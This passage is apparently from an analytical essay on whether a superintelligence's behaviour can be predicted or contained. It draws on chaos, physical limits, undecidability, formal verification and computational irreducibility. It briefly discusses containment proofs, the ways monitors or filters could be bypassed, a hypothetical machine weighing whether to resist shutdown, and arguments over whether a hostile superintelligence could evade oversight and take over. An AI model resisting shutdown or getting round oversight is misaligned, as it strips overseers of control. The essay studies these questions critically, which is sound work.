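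Heninger considers 12 bounces a fundamental limit on prediction, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that no object has both an exact position and an exact velocity. This overstates the principle's effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow prediction of roughly 20 bounces. An error the size of an atom is better understood as a practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. Whether the limit is 12 bounces or 20, the ball soon becomes unpredictable to any intelligence.

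The same limits apply to a superintelligence when it tries to predict the world. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of detailed weather forecasts, which are useful for several days but after about ten days become worse than a guess based on the usual climate of the place. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make it harder even for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods. They present this as a possibility to investigate, since individual neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and not in others.

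Chaos limits some predictions much more than others. We can predict that July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson explain that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

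An agent can also avoid chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well, and catch it again when it comes back, rather than trying to calculate a dozen bounces. The limit of 12 bounces applies to someone who launches the ball and can then only watch. A player who intervenes every few seconds keeps the error small, so a spectator may be able to predict a high score without being able to predict where the ball would have gone on its own. If a superintelligence steers its surroundings in this way, its results may be easier to predict than what would happen without it.

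### What physical law excludes

Some premises hold for every agent, whatever its goals. Even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics, which rule out some acts. As far as physicists know, no signal travels faster than light, and light takes at least three minutes to travel from Mars to Earth. A superintelligence on Earth therefore cannot respond within one minute to an accident on Mars. Forecasters can conclude this without knowing what the superintelligence wants or how it thinks, but they have to assume that it is only on Earth, since it might already have left a copy of itself on Mars.

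Computation has physical limits too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that tried to decipher a message by testing all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys, erasing one bit for each, would need more than 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun would take over 10²² years to produce that much energy.

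This calculation rules out one method of reading the message, but a superintelligence might still find a weakness in the cipher or persuade someone to hand over the key. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. A colder machine would need less energy to erase each bit, and physicists have described *reversible* computers, which in principle could avoid most erasure and the energy it requires. Brcic and Yampolskiy found similar problems in their survey of impossibility theorems, some of which were too specific or relied on unstated assumptions that limited where they applied.

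The laws of physics are also conclusions from experience, so Hume's argument applies to them too. But physicists have tested the speed limit of light extremely thoroughly, so a forecaster has far better grounds for relying on it than on any theory of what an AI will want. The greater danger is that the laws are right but the list of relevant facts is incomplete. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Sun could have shone using the energy sources then known. He thought it had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million, unless there were undiscovered sources. Nuclear fusion was such a source, and the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old.

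## Questions about programs that no algorithm can answer

An AI is a computer program, so a forecaster might one day have a superintelligence's complete code and know every relevant fact about its surroundings. Predicting what it will do would then require only deduction. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can make such deductions for every program, even when the question is only whether the program ever stops.

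### The halting problem

A program that adds two numbers soon stops, while a program that counts upwards from 1 without an end point runs forever. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, which of these will happen. An algorithm solves it only if the algorithm always finishes and always gives the right answer. Turing's proof supposes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction:

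1. Let H be an algorithm that takes the text of any program P and any input I, and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A programmer uses H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D asks H whether P halts when its input is P's own text. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. The programmer runs D on D's own text. If H has answered that D halts, D loops forever. If H has answered that D runs forever, D stops.

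H is wrong about D in both cases, so no algorithm can do what H was supposed to do.

### From halting to other behaviour

A forecaster is more likely to ask whether the courier robot will ever leave the city than whether its program will ever halt. Suppose a checker could answer this question for any program the courier might run. To find out whether an arbitrary program T halts on input I, someone could then give the courier these instructions: "Run T on I in a sealed simulation that can't steer the wheels. When T finishes, leave the city." This courier leaves the city if and only if T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no such checker exists.

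The same is true of any act, not just leaving the city. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

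*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known application of this argument to AI. They imagine a function that takes a program and its input and decides whether running the program will harm humans. They then describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation T in isolation and, if T finishes, carries out an instruction called HarmHumans. An algorithm that could always predict harm could use this program to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no algorithm can always predict harm. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

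That conclusion depends on what they mean by containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Suppose a guard runs only programs that come with a proof of safety. If the proofs are correct, the guard never runs a harmful program, but it also blocks harmless programs that nobody has proved safe, so it doesn't meet the definition. The theorem rules out a guard that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but not a guard that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones too.

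In the journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) qualify their argument by noting that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting problem, and that researchers have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. They infer that in practice, even the best method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will have some small error rate. This is true of a method that must answer yes or no every time, but one that may also answer "don't know" can avoid errors by leaving some questions open.

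Both versions assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program. This assumption makes the argument harder to dismiss, because a single machine that runs whatever program it receives is as hard to predict as all those programs together. But a machine can simulate a program without acting on the result. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could work through the steps of T, and their friends could still be confident that they wouldn't attack anyone when they finished.

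Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists two consequences of Rice's theorem for AI: people cannot contain a superintelligence by recognising its harmful intent ahead of time, and there are limits to verifying software and intelligent agents. They conclude that such results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is right if the guarantee has to come from a method that works for every program, but some individual programs can be guaranteed. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will certainly do nothing else, provided the computer works properly.

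In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system competent at a wide range of tasks. The paper defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance, and a budget of computation, time and memory. Some agents meet this definition and others don't, and whether an agent meets it depends only on its behaviour. Majumdar therefore concludes that no algorithm can correctly certify which agents are AGIs.

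The budget creates a gap in this proof. Rice's theorem is about all programs, and its conclusion can fail for a restricted class of them. Among programs that stop within 1,000 steps, for instance, some print a 1 when given the input 0 and some don't, but anyone can find out which do by running them. Majumdar's agents all keep to a fixed budget, so the proof needs a further argument that the question remains undecidable for them. There may be one, for example if the tasks themselves can involve unlimited computation.

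Majumdar also infers that an agent cannot certify its own general intelligence, so plans for self-improvement that rely on such certificates are ill-posed. If the gap were closed, the theorem would show that no agent has a procedure that gives the right answer about *every* agent. An agent might still be able to give the right answer about itself, or about a successor it had designed to be easy to check, though Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty for agents that rely on their own proofs.

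### One program or all programs

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further still. From Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that some arithmetical statements are neither provable nor refutable from a given set of axioms, it infers that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. This swaps two claims that sound alike:

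- For every checker, there is a program that it fails to judge correctly (∀C ∃P).
- There is a program that every checker fails to judge correctly (∃P ∀C).

Turing and Rice proved that, for certain questions about what programs do, every algorithm fails on some program. It doesn't follow that there is a single program on which every algorithm fails, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

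Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions, never of a single question with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a program controls a courier, and the question is whether the courier will ever leave the city. One simple checker answers "yes" about every program and another answers "no" about every program, so one of them is right about the courier. But a forecaster needs a proof about that particular program to learn which one, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such a proof exists.

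The *busy beaver* problem shows how far people can get with individual programs. It concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some of the machines with *n* internal states and two symbols eventually halt when started on a blank tape, and S(*n*) is the largest number of steps any of them takes before halting. No algorithm can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, it would also make the halting problem solvable for these machines, because a machine still running after S(*n*) steps will never halt.

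Tibor Radó, who invented the Busy Beaver problem, wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady solved it 20 years later, and predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the suspected value for five states. Alfonseca and colleagues used the five-state case to illustrate how hard containment would be, noting that about 40 machines seemed to run forever but that no one had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of mostly amateur researchers has now proved that they do. The group sorted 181,385,789 machines into those that halt and those that don't, proved that the five-state value, S(5), is 47,176,870, and had a computer check every step of the proof.

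They managed this without a universal method. Their main tools were programs called deciders, each of which handles a large family of machines. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes deciders that each detect one kind of endless behaviour and return "unknown" when they don't find it. None of the deciders used in the final proof worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running it. This also counts against the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that predicting harm requires simulating the program, since a proof can establish what a program does without following every step.

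Some individual programs are nevertheless extremely hard to predict. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with only 25 states that halts if and only if Goldbach was wrong, and another with 748 states that halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contradicts itself. If ZF is consistent, the second machine runs forever, but Gödel's work implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. A superintelligence could contain a subroutine like these and make an important decision depend on it, but Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that it would.

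### Adding a time limit

Turing and Rice considered what a program will *ever* do. If the question is only what it will do within a billion steps, a forecaster who knows its input can always find the answer by running a copy for that many steps and then stopping it.

Running a copy of a program to forecast what it will do may be too slow to be useful. On a computer of the same speed, the copy takes as long as the original, so the forecast arrives no earlier than the event. A forecaster who doesn't know the input has to run the copy on many possible inputs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that exhaustively checking a neural network with an input of L bits means covering 2ᴸ cases. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

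Real computers also have limited memory, so even the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. For a memory of only 300 bits, 2ᴹ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues accept that this kind of decidability is worthless in practice. They suggest requiring a system to halt within a manageable limit such as 2⁸⁰ steps, but running that many steps would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

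Even with a time limit, only the program's own outputs become decidable. To predict whether the courier will injure anyone in the next hour, a forecaster needs a model of the street and the people in it as well as the courier's code.

### Programs written to be provable

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle any program. Engineers can avoid this limit by writing only programs that they know how to prove things about. Some programming languages guarantee that every program halts, usually by allowing only repetitions that must end. The courier's programmer could write "do this for each of the 20 parcels on the list", but not "do this until no parcels are left", since new parcels might keep arriving. Coq, the system that checked the busy beaver proof, uses a language of this kind. However, any such language leaves out some programs that always halt, including the one that runs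 programs written in the language itself.

Knowing that a program always halts doesn't settle every question about it. For example, a program that takes an even number greater than 2 and searches for two primes that add up to it always halts, because there are only finitely many smaller primes to try. Whether it succeeds for every such number is Goldbach's conjecture. Melo and colleagues argue that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. This is true of the networks in their example, whose inputs have a fixed length, but not in general of programs whose inputs can be any length.

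Engineers can also prove properties of useful programs in ordinary languages. The standard example is the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the project took around 20 person-years. It assumes, among other things, that the hardware works as intended. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", and that this rules it out for superintelligence, which would use an unrestricted language and take the state of the world as its input. The seL4 example suggests that the language is not the main obstacle, since people can write a provable program in a language that also permits unprovable ones, but taking the world as input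 is a more serious problem.

Melo and colleagues want developers to build AI on this principle, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to find out whether it is safe. They start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, so every resulting system has it too. For example, a single layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, and so does any finite stack of layers.

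An AI agent, however, typically runs a network repeatedly until the network signals that the task is done, and that signal may never come. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the AI a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually outweighs any reward. The counter guarantees a stop as long as it works and the system can't tamper with it. The utility function makes the agent prefer to stop, but the agent still has to act on that preference.

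To make such a system safe as well as guaranteed to halt, Melo and colleagues add a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then provably never produces an output the judge rejects. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and that guaranteed halting doesn't make a system aligned with human values. They also say the same method could produce a provably misaligned model.

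Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only replaces one difficulty with others. A verifier can in principle settle any question about one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, but the search can be impractically long in the worst case. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible specification, whether it holds in all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita adds a theorem about programs that rewrite themselves and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

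This conclusion is stronger than the theorem. The theorem's proof assumes that self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose the courier rewrites its route planner every night, but a filter that it cannot alter still blocks any command to exceed 60 kilometres an hour. One proof that the courier never issues such a command then covers every future version, even though its behaviour keeps changing. This safety proof depends on the courier being unable to alter or bypass the filter, which would be much harder to establish for a superintelligence.

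### What tools can prove about neural networks

Rice's theorem does not prevent us from verifying a network that performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size. The practical problem is the number of possible inputs, which verification tools handle by checking whole ranges at once. Suppose one unit in a network computes max(0, x − y), where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 0.5. The smallest possible result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so two subtractions bound the output for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

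Simple versions of this method can fail to certify true statements, though they never certify false ones. For example, if a later unit subtracts x from itself, the result is always 0, but a tool that stores only the range of x will calculate a range of −1 to 1. More exact tools divide the problem into cases, and the number of cases can double with every unit.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of a family of neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 internal units. One property was that the network would not advise a turn when the other aircraft was far enough away. Newer tools can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They usually prove that no tiny change to the pixels of a particular picture will change the network's answer. Large language models have hundreds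 of billions of parameters or more, and nobody has a comparable proof about what one will do across all conversations.

Size is only part of the problem, because someone also has to state in mathematical terms what the tool should prove. The aircraft property involves distances and advice, which appear as numbers in the network, but no such number corresponds to "harmful". The same paragraph about the lethal dose of a medicine might help a nurse and a poisoner, so harm depends on who reads the text and what they do next. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proof by treating harm as a single instruction that a program either carries out or doesn't. Developers can train a second network to recognise harmful text, but then they can prove at most that every output passes that network's test.

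### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers believe that formal guarantees could still protect people from very capable AI. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a programme for "guaranteed safe AI" that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that either proves the AI meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it will fail to.

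Andrew Dickson criticised such proposals in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that a proof is about symbols and protects people only as far as those symbols match the physical world. The famous successes of verification concern software and chips, where engineers have an exact description of what they are verifying. Nobody has such a description of a human body or a city, or can measure either in enough detail to predict what will happen to it. Dickson doubted that more capable AI would solve this in time, because the problem is largely a lack of data rather than a lack of intelligence.

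Supporters reply that they don't need an exact model. An engineer can show that a bridge will hold without predicting the position of each lorry, by assuming the heaviest load the bridge might have to carry and adding a margin. A cautious model of the world could likewise allow for more possibilities than will ever occur, and a proof that covered all of them would also cover whatever does occur. Supporters also expect AI to make proofs much easier to find. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a small, simple program can check each step. This partly answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so just as hard to certify. This answer applies only when the AI supplies a proof to check.

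The two sides agree more about narrow tasks than about broad ones. For a machine that makes DNA to order, engineers could plausibly prove that the software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, since both the order and the list are strings of letters. Proving that the list contains every dangerous sequence would require a theory of which sequences are dangerous, and biologists don't have one. Dickson's objection is strongest against this second kind of claim, which includes a promise that a superintelligence will do no harm. A cautious model with wide margins helps against accidents, but a superintelligence that wanted to cause harm would search for whatever the model had left out.

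## Systems that can only be predicted by running them

Running a copy of a program may take as long as waiting for the original to finish, so a useful forecast usually needs a shortcut. Some processes may not have one. A process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can compute its result with appreciably less work than running it takes.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s and explains it briefly in an interview in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2003). Astronomers can use a formula to calculate where the Earth will be in a million years, without following it through a million orbits. Wolfram claims that many other systems have no such formula, and that the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step.

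### Rule 30 and Wolfram's claim

Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*, grids of cells that all update their colours at the same moment according to a fixed rule. In the simplest ones, the cells form a row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a next colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

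Under Rule 30, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the present colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that colour. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
row 0           1
row 1          111
row 2         11001
row 3        1101111
row 4       110010001
row 5      11011110111
```

The left edge of the pattern produced by the cellular automaton Rule 30 soon becomes regular, but no one has found a pattern in the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Because the rows keep getting wider, reaching row *n* takes roughly *n*² cell updates, or about a million for row 1,000. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the *n*th cell of the middle column always takes at least about *n* steps.

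A process can look just as disorderly and still have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If the first row is random, every later row looks random too. But a cell's colour 1,024 rows later depends only on the two first-row cells 1,024 places to its left and right. It is black if exactly one of them is black, so one comparison replaces hundreds of thousands of updates.

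Wolfram nevertheless expects shortcuts to be rare. His "principle of computational equivalence" holds that almost any process that isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. His essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains* puts the threshold for such sophistication low and describes the world as "full of computational irreducibility". If he is right, forecasters have no general shortcut for predicting most complicated processes, including the workings of an advanced AI.

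### What mathematicians have proved

Matthew Cook proved that another rule, Rule 110, is *universal*, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. As with the halting problem, some questions about what Rule 110 will eventually do therefore have no algorithm that answers them for every starting row. But universality doesn't make every run irreducible. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, and that doesn't make the person unpredictable.

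Wolfram's broader claim is a conjecture. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) lists Rules 30 and 110 only as candidates for irreducibility, because nobody has proved that either rule lacks a shortcut.

According to the related *time hierarchy theorem*, a computer with appreciably more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. For example, a program can solve some problems with inputs of length *n* in a number of steps proportional to *n*² log² *n*, but no program can solve them in a number proportional to *n*². Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that no one can greatly speed up a program that runs all other programs.

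The argument resembles Turing's proof. Suppose a forecasting program could work out, in a million steps, whether any given program will print 0 or 1 within a billion steps. A programmer could then write a program D that runs the forecaster on D's own code and prints whichever number the forecaster did not predict. D finishes after little more than a million steps, well within the billion, and the forecast is wrong. So no forecaster can take a large shortcut for every program. Like undecidability, this limit concerns methods meant to work for every program, and it doesn't show that Rule 30 or a particular AI lacks a shortcut.

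### Counting bacteria

Some processes look irreducible until someone finds a better method. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of a bacterium that divides in two every generation, as do all its descendants. A program that adds one for every division needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to count the bacteria after *n* generations. A program that doubles the total each generation needs only *n* steps. A third program calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, which takes about log *n* steps.

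For 64 generations, the first program performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ additions and the second performs 64 doublings. The third squares 2 to get 4, squares that to get 16, and reaches 2⁶⁴ after six squarings, without calculating the number of bacteria in generation 63.

An exact definition of irreducibility must specify what counts as skipping steps. Zwirn and Delahaye consider a function *f* that gives a result for every number *n*, such as row *n* of Rule 30. A program can compute *f*(*n*) by producing *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order. They call *f* irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* has to do something close to this. A program's intermediate results may differ from *f*(1), *f*(2) and the rest, but it must be possible to compute those values from them in much less time than the fastest step-by-step method takes for an average step. If the intermediate results had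 to match exactly, a program could appear to skip the steps of Rule 30 just by swapping black and white.

They prove that if a function is irreducible in this sense, no program can beat the fastest step-by-step method by more than a constant factor. Constant factors don't count because, by another theorem, engineers can speed up almost any computation by such a factor, for example by processing several cells at once. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) acknowledges that nobody has yet proved that irreducible functions exist.

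Intuition is a poor guide to which functions are irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye's list of candidates also includes the *n*th prime number, but mathematicians can count the primes below a given number without listing them. For large *n*, using those counts to find the *n*th prime takes far fewer steps than listing all the earlier primes, so the function is reducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem.

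Their definition also applies only to a function with infinitely many values. So irreducibility, like undecidability, can't be a property of a single question, such as whether a particular AI will send a particular email next Tuesday.

### Approximate predictions

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even a proof of irreducibility would rule out only perfect predictions. If irreducibility is only a form of undecidability, scientists could still have several algorithms that each cover many inputs, like the busy beaver deciders. If it instead means that no method is faster in the long run, a method that is slower in the long run may still finish first over a short period. His example is a version of the doubling program with extra steps, which is slower than the program that counts every division until about the tenth generation.

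Even more shortcuts are possible when predictions can be imprecise. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, showed that even some complicated automata become simpler through *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system at lower resolution by merging many detailed states into one. They replaced each block of cells with a single cell and looked for a new rule for these larger cells. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that coarse-graining the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the outcome.

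Rule 90 meets this condition. If an observer keeps only every second cell and every second row, the remaining cells obey Rule 90 exactly, so the observer can predict them without knowing the others. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for automata in every Wolfram class, including at least one universal rule.

Whether such a description is useful depends on what it leaves out. Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions that Rule 110 can turn into Rule 0, which makes every cell white. A forecaster who uses that description will always be right, but only because it discards nearly everything that distinguishes one run from another. Other coarse descriptions keep what people care about. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The people in the office can still predict the air pressure.

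Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that scientists already judge predictions by degree. Meteorologists use the *Brier score*, which compares the probability *p* that a forecaster gave to each outcome with a number *E* that is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. For *n* forecasts, the score is

B = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *E*)²,

where the sum runs over every outcome of every forecast. With two possible outcomes, the best score is 0 and the worst is 2.

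Suppose it rains ten days in a row. A cautious forecaster gives rain a 60 per cent chance on six days and sunshine a 60 per cent chance on the other four. Each good forecast adds 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and each bad one adds 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, so the average score is 0.48, where lower is better. A bold forecaster makes the same choices with 90 per cent confidence and scores 0.66. Someone who knew nothing and said "50 per cent" every day would score 0.5, so the bold forecaster's confidence makes the forecasts worse than those of someone who knew nothing.

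Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that irreducibility doesn't make a process unpredictable for practical purposes, but his argument doesn't show that a good approximate prediction always exists. For example, the middle cell of row one million of the Rule 30 automaton is either black or white, and nobody knows how to predict which one better than chance without running the automaton or something like it.

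### When one detail decides the outcome

Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition suggests that a coarse description of an agent is safe to use if all the detailed states it merges lead to the same result, at the level of detail the forecaster cares about. Suppose the courier takes the motorway if the middle cell of row one million is black and the side streets if it is white. On a quiet day, the courier will arrive by noon on either route, so the description "a courier that delivers by noon" is enough to predict the outcome. If a crash has closed the motorway, the forecaster also needs to know the colour of that cell.

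Coarse descriptions are often more reliable when an agent is pursuing a goal, because the agent corrects its own errors, as a skilled pinball player does. They fail when the agent can't correct an early choice, or when a small difference changes its goal. For example, a wrong digit in an address can send a parcel to another city, however skilled the courier is.

For a superintelligence, the most important outcomes may depend on such details. If a machine valued resisting shutdown and allowing it almost equally, a small change in either estimate could reverse its choice. Someone who knew its general character could then predict most of its behaviour and still be wrong about the act that mattered most. If the machine valued one option far more than the other, a coarse description would be enough to predict its choice. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly the machine prefers one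 option, as well as which one it prefers.

### Running a copy of an AI

Developers who have a model's full program and the numbers that training gave it can predict what it will do by running a copy. Irreducibility rules out only quicker methods. But the copy must receive the same inputs as the original, including everything users type and every result from a search or another program. Language models also choose each word partly at random, so the copy needs the same random numbers. Even then, two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently and produce different text.

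To predict an agent that acts in the world, the forecaster also needs a model of its surroundings. Even a perfect copy of the courier's program will give the wrong forecast if engineers test it in a simulated city where drivers always give way, because real drivers don't always do so.

When developers can't reproduce the exact inputs a system will receive, they can run many copies on typical inputs and count how often something happens. This predicts how often the system will do it, but not what the system will do in a particular case. If 1,000 independent runs contain no harmful act, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That still allows for nearly 3,000 harmful acts in a million uses. The estimate also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

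Developers already have shortcuts for predicting language models. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few words a large model will write, and the large model checks all the predictions at once. In 2023 engineers at Google reported that this made large models two to three times faster, which is possible only because the small model is often right. Much of what a large model writes can therefore be predicted with a fraction of the computation. But the words the small model gets wrong may be the important ones, such as the answer at the end of a long calculation.

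There is no program to copy for a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist. Once its makers have the program, they could run it on an isolated computer before connecting it to anything else. This would still be a prediction of how the superintelligence would behave in the world, but they would already have built and run the machine they were worried about.

### Irreducibility as a definition of agency

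Some writers treat unpredictability as part of being an agent. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims to prove that questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable, and that such a system is therefore irreducible. If this were right, nobody could in general predict an autonomous superintelligence without running it.

The argument depends on a faulty definition of irreducibility. Azadi calls a process P irreducible if, for almost all inputs *i*,

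K(P(*i*) | *i*) ≥ T(*i*) − *c*.

K(P(*i*) | *i*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs P(*i*) given the input *i*. T(*i*) is the number of steps P takes, and *c* is a constant. The formula therefore compares the length of one program with the time another takes to run.

If P is a deterministic program, P itself produces the output from the input, so the shortest program that does so can be no longer than P plus a fixed number of bits for translating between programming languages. K therefore has the same upper limit for every input, however long P runs. Suppose a program for Rule 30 is 1,000 bits long. Given the row number, the same 1,000 bits produce row 1,000 or row 1,000,000, but the work rises from about a million updates to about a trillion. K stays below its limit while T keeps growing, so Rule 30 fails the definition. Only deterministic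 processes that stop within a fixed number of steps on almost all inputs can satisfy it, and nobody needs a shortcut to predict those.

Zwirn and Delahaye had already rejected a simpler definition based on Kolmogorov complexity. They pointed out that an automaton that adds one black cell to each end of a black row would satisfy it, even though its behavior is easy to predict. A function that answers only yes or no would fail it, however hard the answers were to compute, because its outputs never become complex.

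Azadi's argument would still fail if the definition were replaced. He describes an autonomous agent as one that has its own internal states, generates actions partly from them, and exchanges information with its surroundings. He then argues that such an agent must be universal, meaning able to carry out every computation, if it aims to achieve arbitrary goals. But a thermostat with a timer fits the description, and giving it an ambitious goal would not make it universal. Azadi also treats Cook's work as helping to establish that Rule 110 is irreducible, but Cook proved only that it is universal.

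Even if Azadi's theorems were correct, by his own account they wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. He says that AI systems can't have genuine agency, however complex they are, and recommends external controls and rigorous verification of what their algorithms do.

### What a superintelligence could not foresee

Irreducibility also limits what a superintelligence can predict. In his 2026 essay on AI policy, *2023*, Ball uses this limit as part of an argument that even a hostile superintelligence would fail to take over the world. He imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence sees a map of the planet and must predict exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the answer faster than the physical process itself, so even a superintelligence would have to wait.

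Irreducibility alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it sets a minimum number of steps for a computation, not a minimum amount of time. A computer that performs the same steps faster than nature would finish first, and climate scientists already simulate decades of weather in weeks. The superintelligence's main difficulty would be that the map omits details that affect where the water goes. Ball also asks for the exact positions and explicitly sets aside a general forecast, which might be all that a superintelligence needed. It could expect water to collect in the lowest basins, and it could dig a canal wherever it wanted a river.

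Two replies object that Ball requires too much of a superintelligence. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* accepts that a superintelligence could not predict every complex system perfectly, but argues that it would only have to deal with such systems better than people do. *what if superintelligence is just weak* likewise argues that a machine could be dangerous without being omniscient. One commenter on that post adds that Ball's argument, if it worked, would also show that humans could not cause human extinction.

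These replies answer only Ball's argument from irreducibility. He also says that a takeover would require capital, secret knowledge and a way past human oversight, and that his confidence comes from the combination. He adds that better models of the world come mostly from experiments, which take time. By the first reply's estimate, 10,000 copies of a machine, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of work in a day. That would help wherever the necessary data already existed, but it would not make a crop grow or a disease run its course any sooner.

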